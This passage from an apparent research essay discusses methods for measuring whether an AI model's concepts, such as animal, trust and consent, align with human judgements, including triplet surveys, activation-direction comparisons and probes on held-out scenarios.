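Collecting the human answers takes a lot of work. Forty categories with one picture each give 9,880 possible triplets. Covering them all would take about 150 people, with five answers per triplet and 330 triplets per person, as in the Levels dataset. A thousand pictures give 166 million triplets, so researchers would have to use a sample. They would also need separate answers for typicality, lookalikes and new properties. The result with 1% paired data suggests that a small set of shared examples may be enough to anchor a comparison, but Dhimoila and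 colleagues showed this only for pairs of models. A person's answer is a choice or a rating, which contains much less information than an embedding.

People also disagree about whether to call humans, insects or corals animals, so the battery should report how often the model agrees with each person and how often people agree with each other. Following the idea of task-sufficient alignment, a model's answer on an item that divides people should count for or against it only if the task depends on that item. For example, whether coral is an animal doesn't matter when checking a flat for allergens, but it does when drafting a law on the export of animals.

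Concepts that can't be pictured, such as harm and consent, are the hardest to test. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) shows one approach for the concept of trust. It compares a language model's internal activity on prompts that demonstrate a concept with its activity on prompts that show the opposite, and averages the difference over all the layers to get one direction per concept. It then treats two concepts as closely related if the cosine between their directions is unusually high compared with other pairs. Because this threshold is relative, the result needs to be compared with human judgements of the same pairs. Some pairs will always be more similar than the rest, even if the model relates all the concepts differently from people.

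Most of the battery can be adapted to text. For consent, researchers could train a probe on examples about surgery and contracts, then test it on a held-out category such as sharing medical data. A cue-conflict case might describe someone who says "I agree" under threat, where the words suggest consent but the situation rules it out. To test inference, researchers could add that a patient who gave permission was never told about a serious risk, and check whether the model concludes that the permission no longer holds.

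People would disagree more about consent than about animals, and it would be much harder to rule out that a model passed by reproducing what people usually write. A picture of a cat gives a model evidence about cats that doesn't depend on what anyone has written about them, but with consent, the test cases, the human answers and most of what the model has learned are all in words. Using new and unusual scenarios would make it less likely that the model could pass this way, but people are also least likely to agree on those scenarios.
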